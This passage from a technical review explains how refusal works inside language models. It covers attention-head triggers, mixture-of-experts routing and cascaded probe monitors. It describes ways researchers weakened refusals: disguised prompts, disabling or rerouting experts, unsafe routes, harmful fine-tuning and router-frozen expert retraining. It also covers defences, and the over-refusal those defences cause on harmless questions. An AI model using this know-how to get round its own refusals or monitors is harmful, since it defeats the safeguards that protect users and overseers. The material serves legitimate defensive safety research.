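The percentages are small, but in Qwen they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and no flip produced a combined score as high as the real one. The gate is also easy to overlook because it supplies less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen's output, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads on that measure. Frank tested only ten heads in Qwen with swaps, so a stronger trigger could exist among the rest.

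On sensitive political prompts, the gate in Qwen attends to the word that makes the prompt sensitive, while on a harmless version of the same prompt it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position. They seem to strengthen the gate's output without processing the request again. If so, they could not correct the gate when it fails to detect sensitive content.

Frank ran the screening tests on nine more models, from six labs and with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but did not remove the gate to see how later heads changed. Each model had a candidate gate, with a necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. These results are more tentative, and testing with a small set of prompts can identify the wrong head. In a Llama model, the leading candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120.

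Removing the gate has surprisingly little effect on what a model writes. In Frank's test, people labeled Phi-4-mini's answers to harmful requests without knowing which heads were disabled. The intact model refused 33 out of 33 times, and the model without its gate refused 32 times. Refusals fell to 8 only when Frank disabled ten heads spread over several layers. In Gemma, disabling a whole group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to an automated check. Refusal of plainly worded requests therefore doesn't depend on a single component.

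### When the gate acts too early

The gate matters more when a request is disguised. Frank changed the written form of the prompts but left their meaning recoverable, and the models mostly treated them as puzzles to solve. The peak signal of a sensitive request fell by 66% in Qwen, 70% in Gemma and 88% in Phi-4-mini. The gate's measured effect fell by about 99% in Gemma and Phi-4-mini and by 70% in Qwen.

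The failure seems to be partly due to timing. In Qwen, the detection signal for a plain request forms at layers 15 and 16, and the gate sits at layer 17. A disguised request still looked harmless at the gate's layer. In the Phi model, the signal rose above the level of harmless prompts only several layers later. The gate acts before that signal appears, and later layers can affect it only indirectly, through words the model has already written. Frank leaves open whether the late signal means the model has understood the request, because the signal could also come from processing unusual text.

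Frank then took the gate's activations from the plain version of each request and inserted them while Phi-4-mini read the disguised version. The model had refused none of the 120 disguised requests before this change, and it refused 58 (48%) afterward. In those cases, the model could still produce a refusal and had lacked only the signal to start one. An automated rule counted the refusals, and nobody checked its labels by hand. On Qwen, the same kind of repair restored no refusals, even with ten heads at once, but the rule had counted only 9 refusals among the 120 plain requests, so there were few to restore.

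Removing the gate hardly affects refusal of plain requests, yet restoring it brings back refusal for almost half of the disguised ones. Both results make sense if several components can start a refusal. The others would make up for a missing gate on a plain request, but all of them may fail together on a disguised one, and restoring one is then often enough. Frank found other pathways, including feed-forward blocks that supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen. A practical response would be to avoid relying on a single early signal and to test whether detectors in deeper layers catch what the gate misses, though Frank has not tested such a defence.

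### How a router picks experts

Frank had to search for the gate, and the three models in the table have no expert router. In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, the designers build a router into most layers, and the experts it chooses among are feed-forward networks. For each token, the router multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, which gives one score per expert:

$$z = Wh$$

It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is a weighted sum:

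$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, E_i(h), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

Mixtral 8x7B works this way, with eight experts per layer and $k = 2$. Some other models calculate the weights over all the experts before choosing, so the chosen weights add up to less than one. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, which makes 4,800 choices for a 100-token prompt.

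Because the router drops every expert outside the top $k$, a slight change in the scores can replace one expert with another. This could happen in a hypothetical layer with four experts and $k = 2$ if the scores of experts B and C each moved by 0.06.

| Expert | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 0 |
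| C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| D | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The layer no longer uses expert B, and C now supplies more than a quarter of the output. If the layer used all four experts, the same change would have only lowered B's weight from 0.22 to 0.21.

The swap's effect on a refusal depends on what the experts contribute. Suppose A pushes towards refusal with a strength of 0.5, B pushes towards it with a strength of 4, and C pushes the other way, at −1. The swap then reduces the experts' combined push from 1.51 to 0.08. But the layer adds this output to the residual stream, which already carries the results of attention and of earlier layers. If those contribute a push of 6, the total falls only from 7.51 to 6.08, and the model may well still refuse.

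Swaps of this kind should be easy in a model whose router gives experts similar probabilities. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks 4 of 32 experts. Any four would have 12.5% of the total probability if it were spread evenly, and *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* measured just 15% for the chosen four. The top expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so replacing the fourth would change nearly a quarter of the experts' combined output.

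### Topic changes the route more than harm does

Several groups have weakened refusals by interfering with routing choices. In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) disabled 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model, and its refusal rate fell by 22%. SteerMoE, a method from Fayyaz and colleagues, changes a model's behaviour, including its refusals, by switching selected experts on or off as the model runs. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reported "unsafe routes", combinations of routing choices that turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

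These results may mean that the router detects harmful requests and sends them to experts that specialise in refusing. But disabling an expert could weaken refusals even if harmless requests used that expert just as often, so researchers have to compare the routes of harmful and harmless requests to find out whether they differ.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, made this comparison by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of routing weights, which is 0 when the weights are identical and grows the more they differ. They also counted how many of the eight most heavily used experts in each layer were the same.

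They first fed the model the same harmful prompt with each of two prewritten answers, one that refused and one that complied. For comparison, they used refusals of different harmful prompts. Next, they took harmless coding and translation tasks and added a prefix that makes the model refuse. Finally, they rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with a similar topic and structure, so that a request for instructions on stealing an identity became one about obtaining a legal identity.

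| Comparison | Divergence | Top experts shared, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt (three models) | 0.005–0.043 | 7.2–7.9 |
| Refusing different harmful prompts (three models) | 0.031–0.349 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Coding task with and without the refusal prefix | 0.010 | 7.0 |
| Translation task with and without the refusal prefix | 0.035 | 7.7 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.338 | 2.9 |
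| Harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite | 0.101 | not given |
| Two unrelated harmful prompts | 0.236 | not given |
| Two unrelated harmless prompts | 0.228 | not given |

Changing the topic altered the route far more than changing the response did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the router mostly picks experts by subject, and that those same experts then help determine whether the model refuses. If so, a chemistry question goes to much the same experts whether or not it is dangerous, and there is no separate set of refusal experts that the router could fail to select.

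The evidence for this is suggestive, but each comparison has a weakness. The comparison with prewritten answers covers only the answer tokens. In Frank's Qwen model, the signal towards refusal was already present at the end of the prompt. If refusal is determined equally early in mixture-of-experts models, this comparison starts too late to capture it. The refusal prefix leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, which must account for some of the similarity, and coding and translation are very different tasks.

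The rewritten prompts are the most direct test of harmful intent, but Zhang and colleagues list only seven pairs, and some of the rewrites change more than the intent. One turns a question about breaking into a marriage into a question about courtship. The divergence between a harmful prompt and its rewrite was 43% of that between two unrelated harmful prompts, so the router did respond to the changes, though possibly only to the new words.

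All the figures are also averages over tokens and layers, so they could hide a swap at one decisive token. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments with the same figures, but it is not independent confirmation because several of the researchers worked on both papers.

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026), a larger comparison by another group, provides better evidence of the overlap. It tested five mixture-of-experts models, each on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In each model, four to seven of the ten experts used most on harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless prompts. The divergence between the two sets' overall patterns of expert use was only 0.007 to 0.041. These values are not directly comparable with those in the table, because pooling hundreds of prompts smooths out the differences between individual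 ones.

In all five models, harmful prompts concentrated on somewhat fewer experts than harmless ones, with the largest difference in OLMoE. But these differences would give a monitor little basis for recognising harmful requests from overall expert use.

Siddiky (2026) reported a similar result in a smaller study of Mixtral, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, which used ten prompts of each kind. On average, it took 151 of the model's 256 experts to account for 80% of the routing for a harmless prompt and 154 for a harmful one. Both kinds of prompt used most of the experts to a similar extent, and only a few experts were used clearly more for one kind than the other.

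### Busy experts and influential ones

How often a router picks an expert is weak evidence of how much that choice matters, so an auditor can't conclude that routing has little to do with safety just because harmful and harmless prompts share most of their route. Siddiky and colleagues therefore used a second measure, gradient sensitivity, which estimates how much the model's error in predicting the words of a prompt would change if the router weights for one expert changed slightly. Measuring sensitivity requires an extra backward calculation through the network, whereas usage is just a count of the router's choices.

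The two measures give very different results for Mixtral. It took 151 to 154 experts to cover 80% of usage, but only 52 to cover 80% of the sensitivity for a harmless prompt and 58 for a harmful one. Usage was most selective in layers 8 to 15, while sensitivity was concentrated in the final layers, so an auditor who followed usage would examine the wrong part of the network.

Siddiky and colleagues then checked which measure better identified the experts that refusals depend on. They made small sets of experts unavailable and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. In 24 of 25 comparisons between sets of equal size, the set chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than the one chosen by usage. The table shows the fewest refusals they reached with the sensitivity measure.

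| Model | Top experts shared by harmful and harmless prompts, of 10 | Refusals, intact model | Refusals, lowest after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 58 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7 | 94 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 | 82 | 59 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 | 34 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 | 94 | 74 |

Disabling experts that handled only about 5% of OLMoE's routing for harmful prompts cut refusals from 34 to 9. Disabling experts chosen by usage instead increased refusals. An auditor who tested only the experts chosen by usage would have concluded that disabling experts made OLMoE safer.

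The 25 comparisons are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would be, because they use five overlapping sets of experts in each of five models. Sensitivity concerns the prediction of the prompt's own words, not safety, and Siddiky and colleagues warn against treating it as a "safety gradient". It is unclear why sensitivity finds experts that matter to refusal.

Four of the five models in the table kept at least 70% of their refusals. The exception, OLMoE, had refused only about a third of the harmful prompts to begin with. Siddiky had earlier found similar effects in Mixtral. In two experiments with 100 harmful prompts each, refusals fell from 24 to 14 and from 34 to 22. However, the unmodified model's refusal count differed by ten between the experiments, about as much as the interventions changed it.

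Changing a model's routing can make its answers worse in ways unrelated to safety, and careless scoring can count this as a loss of refusal. When Zhang and colleagues tested SteerMoE on five models, a classifier judged 47.1% of the answers harmful, compared with 3.1% for the unmodified models. After they excluded broken, irrelevant and vague text, the figure fell to 12.9%. They were comparing SteerMoE with their own method, which gave them a reason to look for its faults, but the explanation is plausible. If experts specialise by topic, forcing a token to the wrong ones should make the model worse at that topic. Siddiky and colleagues found no broken answers in their experiments, so a model can refuse less without becoming less coherent.

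Refusals may survive partly because of the signal that bypasses the experts. To estimate its size, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* compares steering a layer's whole output with steering only the experts' part of it, at the same place. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message), steering only the experts' part had 76% of the full effect on average. With a system prompt about safety, this fell to 46%. The paper suggests this is because attention reads the instruction and passes it on directly, while the experts hold what the model learned about refusal in training. That would fit Frank's finding of a trigger among the attention heads, though nobody has yet isolated attention's share in these models.

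### When safety training changes the route

Routing may not stay neutral after further training, even though routes in released models are similar. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how safety training that can adjust both the experts and the router can make a model safer simply by sending harmful requests to experts that already refuse well. The experts that gave harmful answers remain unchanged, so a prompt that reaches them can still get a harmful answer.

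Liang and colleagues tested whether trained refusals depend on routing by training models in the usual way, with every parameter free to change, and then restoring the original routing. The safety gains collapsed. If training had corrected the experts themselves, the models should have stayed safe under the original routing. The new refusals in these models therefore depended on the router's choice, which is a reason to train the experts and the router separately.

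This is stronger evidence than a comparison of routes, because the researchers changed the routing and observed the result. It also limits how far Zhang and colleagues' conclusion extends, because they studied models as their developers released them, while Liang and colleagues added their own safety training. A developer who retrains a mixture-of-experts model cannot assume that its refusals depend on routing as little as they did before.

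### Whether misroutes cause ordinary failures

The claim that routing errors are to blame when a mixture-of-experts model answers harmful requests without tampering needs further evidence. Jiang and colleagues say that the manipulation they performed "may naturally occur". This is plausible because experts can be nearly tied, so a change of wording could be enough to swap one for another. But finding an unsafe route by deliberate search shows only that it exists, not how often ordinary prompts lead to it.

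Other evidence comes from jailbreaks. Lai and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts led to similar patterns of expert use, but disguising the harmful prompts shifted the pattern noticeably. Liang and colleagues found that some experts were more active when a model answered disguised harmful requests than when it refused the original versions. One would expect both findings if misrouting caused the failures.

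We would also expect these results if refusals didn't depend on routing. A disguise changes the words of a request and often its apparent topic, and the router responds strongly to topic, so the route would shift even if that had no effect on the refusal. The model might comply because its attention heads failed to detect the harm, as in Frank's experiments, and the new route might be only a side effect of the new wording.

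A direct test would start with ordinary harmful requests that a model wrongly answered. Researchers would pair each one with a similar request that the model refused, impose the routing from the refused request, and count how many refusals returned. They would also need to impose routing from unrelated requests, to check whether any disturbance has the same effect. Frank's restoration of the gate in Phi-4-mini has this form, but it involved an attention head in a model without experts and used disguised requests. None of these studies measured what share of ordinary failures correct expert routing would have prevented.

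## Training mixture-of-experts models to stay safe when routing changes

If a mixture-of-experts model refuses harmful requests only because its router sends them to certain experts, anything that later changes the routing can remove the refusals. Fine-tuning can do this, and so can an attacker who tampers with the router. Developers can try to keep harmful requests on the routes that led to refusals, or train more of the network to refuse so that refusals depend less on routing.

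### How fine-tuning changes the route

Companies that sell access to a model often let customers fine-tune it on their own examples. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured what this does to the routing of harmful requests. They compared the probabilities that a router gives its experts before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For a harmful request $x$, the routing drift is

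$$d(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, p^{\text{after}}\big) = \sum_i p_i^{\text{before}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{before}}}{p_i^{\text{after}}}$$

If a router gave three experts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before fine-tuning, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 afterwards, the drift would be 0.21.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on a mix of 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones. In both cases, routing drift and the share of harmful answers rose together, and both rose much further with the harmful examples. The correlation was strong, but any two quantities that climb steadily during training will correlate, so it doesn't show that the drift caused the harmful answers.

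In most of the experiments, fine-tuning changed only small LoRA adapters in the attention layers, so the router and expert weights stayed the same. Routing changed because attention passed different hidden states to the router. Those hidden states could also have weakened refusals directly, whichever experts received them, which makes the cause of the weaker refusals harder to identify.

### Holding the route in place

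Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, penalises drift during fine-tuning. (It shares only its name with the system that combines LoRA experts trained on unsafe answers.) Before fine-tuning starts, the developer runs the original model on 100 harmful instructions and stores the router's scores $z$ for the last token of each, at every layer. Training then alternates between ordinary steps on the customer's data and steps that reduce

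$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,l} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(z^{\text{before}}/\tau) \,\Vert\, \operatorname{softmax}(z^{\text{now}}/\tau)\big)$$

where $l$ is the layer and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 exaggerates the differences between experts, so the penalty concentrates on those the router favoured most. At $\tau = 0.5$, the penalty for the change in the three-expert example rises from 0.21 to 0.81. By default, the penalty steps come only once per pass through the data, and they added about 2% to the training time.

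The table shows results for models fine-tuned on the mix with 500 harmful examples. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. Before fine-tuning, no model gave harmful answers to more than 3% of the test requests.

| Model and task | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, SafeMoE | Task score, no defence | Task score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 62% | 5% | 49.3 | 48.9 |
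| OLMoE, database queries | 64% | 17% | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 49% | 0% | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 37% | 1% | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 70% | 1% | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 72% | 4% | 70.1 | 69.1 |

Task scores never fell by more than one point, partly because Kim and colleagues chose the smallest $\tau$ that kept the drop within 1%. They also fine-tuned five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, only on harmful examples. SafeMoE cut harmful answers from 67–84% to 2–8%.

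SafeMoE works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies its penalty. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do this, but someone who downloads the weights can train them without it. SafeMoE also copies the original model's routes, so it helps little where that model was already unsafe. Liang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, tested SafeMoE on OLMoE against three kinds of jailbreak. The share of harmless answers rose only from 47% to 53%, from 10% to 18% and from 24% to 30%.

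### Repairing the experts that jailbreaks reach

Liang and colleagues' own method, Routing-Aware Safety Alignment (RASA), retrains experts before it adjusts the router. It starts from pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, RASA computes

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain})$$

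and selects the 10–15% of experts in each layer with the highest values. With the router frozen, it trains only these experts, minimising the ordinary prediction error on refusals written for the jailbreak prompts. It then freezes all the experts and trains the router to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{router}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\Vert\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

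where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p$ is the average routing distribution. This moves disguised requests towards the routes of their plain versions. The cycle runs three times. Freezing the router at the start stops training from simply rerouting harmful requests, as ordinary safety training can.

After training on a mix of three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmful answers to 0%, 0% and 2% of new requests, down from 53%, 90% and 76%. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave none, down from 91–96%. Scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks mostly held steady or rose. But needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 17% to 24% for OLMoE and from 5% to 24% for Qwen.

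Those tests used the same kinds of jailbreak as the training. A Qwen model trained only on persuasive rewritings still gave harmful answers to every prompt from FlipAttack, which alters the order of a request's characters. With RASA, OLMoE gave harmless answers to only 20% of attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. A version of RASA designed for conversations raised this to 45–55%.

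RASA's method of selecting experts may not be what makes it work. When Liang and colleagues restored the original weights of the selected experts in a repaired OLMoE model, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%, so the protection does depend on the changes to the selected experts. But training random experts instead also gave nearly complete protection against the attack used in training, though it raised needless refusals by 22 to 72 percentage points more than RASA did. Careful selection seems to matter more for limiting needless refusals than for blocking the attack.

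RASA and SafeMoE also single out opposite ends of the same network, OLMoE. Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers, and penalising drift in only the upper half worked about as well as penalising it in every layer. RASA selected 86–96% of its experts from the first four of the 16 layers. Liang and colleagues attribute this to routing in the early layers, which varies a lot between batches of prompts. When they averaged over batches, the selected experts were spread almost evenly across the layers.

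### Moving refusals to other experts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, treat the choice of experts to retrain as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of reshaping one distribution into another at the lowest cost. They rank experts by how often the router picks them on 500 safety prompts and 500 general ones. In preliminary tests, retraining rarely used experts damaged general ability, while retraining the experts used most on safety prompts brought limited gains. Their cost function therefore favours experts somewhat below the top:

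$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + a)(100 - f)^2}$$

Here $f$ is an expert's percentile rank, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least, and $a$ is a constant that softens the penalty for the most used experts. The penalty is lowest at $f = (100 - 2a)/3$, which is the 20th percentile when $a = 20$, the setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With that setting, the penalty is about 1.3 times this minimum for the most used expert and about 23 times the minimum for one at the 90th percentile.

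MESA then looks for a routing distribution $\pi$ that uses cheap experts without moving far from the existing distribution $p$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, p)$$

For a single token, where the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to one, the solution is

$$\pi_i^* \propto p_i \, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

An expert that the router almost never picks therefore stays almost unused, however low its cost. A version of this calculation over the whole model determines which experts to retrain, selecting 15% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10% of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

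During training, the selected experts learn from safe answers while the router learns to match $\pi^*$ on harmful prompts. On general prompts, MESA sets the cost to zero, which makes the original routing the target. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the error in predicting the safe answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}$ is the KL divergence between the target routing and the router's current output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance.

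On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, MESA reduced unsafe answers from 56.6% to 9.1% for DeepSeek and from 24.7% to 2.4% for Qwen. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of those prompts, down from 47.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better at 24.9%.

MESA most clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on usefulness. DeepSeek's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.0% to 66.1% with MESA but fell to 16.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen's GSM8K score barely changed under MESA, but its scores fell by about six points on a coding benchmark and almost five on a test of graduate-level science.

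### Training the experts that always run

Some mixture-of-experts models also have shared experts, which process every token alongside the experts that the router picks. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) applies safety training to these shared experts. A shared expert always runs, so its selector recall is 100% by construction and only its performance remains to be tested. The approach cannot help Mixtral, OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts.

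SEAL attaches LoRA add-ons to the shared experts and freezes everything else, so it trains at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. The training data are about 41,000 prompts, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$. The objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

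Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A variant, SEAL++, also penalizes changes along the neurons that already respond most differently to harmful prompts, to avoid overwriting whatever safety they provide.

The table gives attack success rates before and after SEAL. The fine-tuning column covers attacks in which the attacker trains the model on 300 harmful examples after SEAL is in place. The last column is the average score on five general benchmarks.

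| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

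SEAL reduces general ability very little and works well against plain harmful requests, but many jailbreaks still succeed. Its fine-tuning results look poor next to SafeMoE's, but the comparison is unfair because SafeMoE is applied during the harmful training, while SEAL has to withstand training that someone else controls.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether it matters which experts are trained. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they applied the SEAL++ procedure to routed experts instead of shared ones, with about the same number of trainable parameters. Attack success on plain harmful requests fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, compared with 13.1% when they trained the shared experts and 8.2% when they trained both. Jailbreaks, however, succeeded more often after training both kinds (61.8%) than after training shared experts alone (56.5%).

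### What happens when the router is disturbed

Nobody has compared all four methods in the same test. The table lists the most comparable results available, as rates of harmful answers or successful attacks.

| Method and model | Disturbance | Comparison model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASA, OLMoE | Original routes forced back on jailbreak prompts | 39–46% (full fine-tuning) | 4–6% |
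| RASA, OLMoE | Attack that avoids the repaired experts | 60% (full fine-tuning) | 12% |
| MESA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Attack that alters routes token by token | 0% (full fine-tuning) | 0% |
| SEAL, DeepSeekMoE-16B | Neurons removed from routed experts | 74.2% (original model) | 13.8% |
| SEAL, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Neurons removed from routed experts | 5.9% (original model) | 13.2% |

SafeMoE is not included because Kim and colleagues measured routing drift during fine-tuning but did not tamper with the router afterwards. The method is designed to preserve existing refusals and does not train the model to make new ones. If someone later forced harmful requests onto other experts, there is no obvious reason the model would refuse them more reliably than the original.

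The most direct evidence is for RASA, because Liang and colleagues also restored the original routes in models repaired with it. Full fine-tuning of OLMoE had reduced harmful answers to jailbreak prompts to 0–1%, but restoring the original routes brought back more than half of the harmful answers that fine-tuning had removed. RASA's repairs mostly survived the same test. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the fully fine-tuned models also refused at least half of the harmless XSTest questions, so some of the safety they lost may have been a habit of refusing almost anything.

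In the other RASA test, an attacker with access to the weights searched for text to append to a request that would make the model comply and keep the request away from the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model. The test covers a single attack on a small model, but that attack was designed to defeat RASA.

Sun and colleagues tested MESA by disabling experts while the model was running, choosing them at random or taking the five or ten most active on safety prompts. In most settings, MESA stayed safer than both the original model and a version trained with a method from *SAFEx*, which strengthens the experts already handling harmful requests. But Siddiky and colleagues found that how often an expert is used is a poor guide to how much refusals depend on it, so disabling the experts that refusals are most sensitive to might do more damage.

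Sun and colleagues also ran an attack from Jiang and colleagues that searches for unsafe routes one token at a time. It never succeeded against MESA or ordinary fine-tuning, but it succeeded 15.4% of the time against the *SAFEx* method. Because ordinary fine-tuning did as well as MESA, the result doesn't show that moving refusals to other experts made the difference. Finally, Sun and colleagues scaled the routed experts' contribution to each layer's output, using multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5, without changing the rule for picking experts. MESA still gave safe answers to at least 93% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 40% and 49% for the original model.

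SEAL's test is also indirect. The attacker finds the neurons in the routed experts that respond most differently to harmful prompts and sets them to zero, which resembles a router failing to reach the right experts. SEAL compensated well on DeepSeekMoE, but on Qwen3.5 the protected model became more harmful than the unprotected one. When Meng and colleagues combined this attack with jailbreaks, SEAL made Qwen3.5 11 points worse and GLM four points worse.

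Meng and colleagues point to the small size of Qwen3.5's shared expert, which has 512 neurons per layer against 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. They also suspect that training the shared expert altered the routing. SEAL never changes the router's weights, but a shared expert changes the hidden state that routers in later layers take as input. Routing also affects the shared experts, even though they always run, because earlier routed experts help produce the hidden state that each shared expert takes as input.

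### Whether protecting the router is enough

If the experts compute the refusal, an unchanged route may still lead to an expert that no longer refuses. Zhang and colleagues, who found that routing mostly follows topic, demonstrated this with an attack in which they froze the router and retrained five to eight experts in each of five models. A classifier then judged, on average, 78.6% of the answers to harmful requests to be harmful.

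Experiments that train only part of a model support the objection. When Liang and colleagues left out RASA's expert training and adjusted only the router, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 18% of FlipAttack prompts, compared with 47% with no defence. When they trained only the experts, 88–100% of answers to each attack used in training were still harmless. On a Qwen model trained against FlipAttack, omitting router training raised the share of harmless answers to a different jailbreak from 50% to 90%.

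Router training seems to contribute more in MESA. On DeepSeek, training only the router raised the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 43.4% to 60.2%. Training only the selected experts raised it to 76.2%, and the full method raised it to 90.9%.

A result from Kim and colleagues seems to contradict the objection. They fine-tuned every parameter of OLMoE, experts included, on the mix containing harmful examples. Harmful answers rose to 58% without SafeMoE and only to 2% with it, which they take as confirmation that routing is central to safety. But SafeMoE affects more than the router. Its penalty keeps the routing scores $z = Wh$ steady at every layer, which also restricts how far the hidden state $h$ can move, and it can do this by changing attention and earlier experts. SafeMoE may therefore be preserving a refusal signal that has little to do with the choice of experts. Fine-tuning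 a model without SafeMoE and then restoring only the original choice of experts would help separate the two explanations.

RASA and MESA answer the objection most directly because both retrain the experts that harmful requests reach. SEAL answers it by training the shared experts, which need no router, provided they are large enough. SafeMoE answers it only if the experts still refuse the harmful requests they receive, or if its penalty preserves refusals in some other way.

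*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* suggests that part of the refusal signal also bypasses the experts, and Frank found attention heads that trigger refusal in models without experts. RASA, MESA and SEAL leave attention unchanged, while SafeMoE, the most focused on routing of the four methods, adjusts it.

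## Cheap checks that decide when expensive checks run

Developers can also leave a model as it is and run separate classifiers over its conversations. The most capable classifiers are themselves language models, so running them on every exchange is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of each exchange. A cascade reduces this cost by running the expensive check only on exchanges that a cheap check escalates. If the cheap check escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the expensive one flags 1% of those, only 0.1% of harmless exchanges are refused.

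Probes need especially little compute because they read activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### The first stage limits the whole cascade

In the simplest cascade, an exchange that the first stage passes gets no further check. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and $r_{2|1}$ the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage catches. The recall of the whole system is

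$$r = r_1 \cdot r_{2|1} \le r_1$$

Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 99% of those it receives. Of 10,000 harmful exchanges, 9,500 reach the second stage, which catches 9,405. The system's recall is therefore 94.05%, and 500 of the 595 misses never reached the second stage.

| First-stage recall | Second-stage recall on escalated cases | System recall | Missed, of 10,000 |
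|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 94.05% | 595 |
| 95% | 100% | 95.00% | 500 |
| 97% | 99% | 96.03% | 397 |
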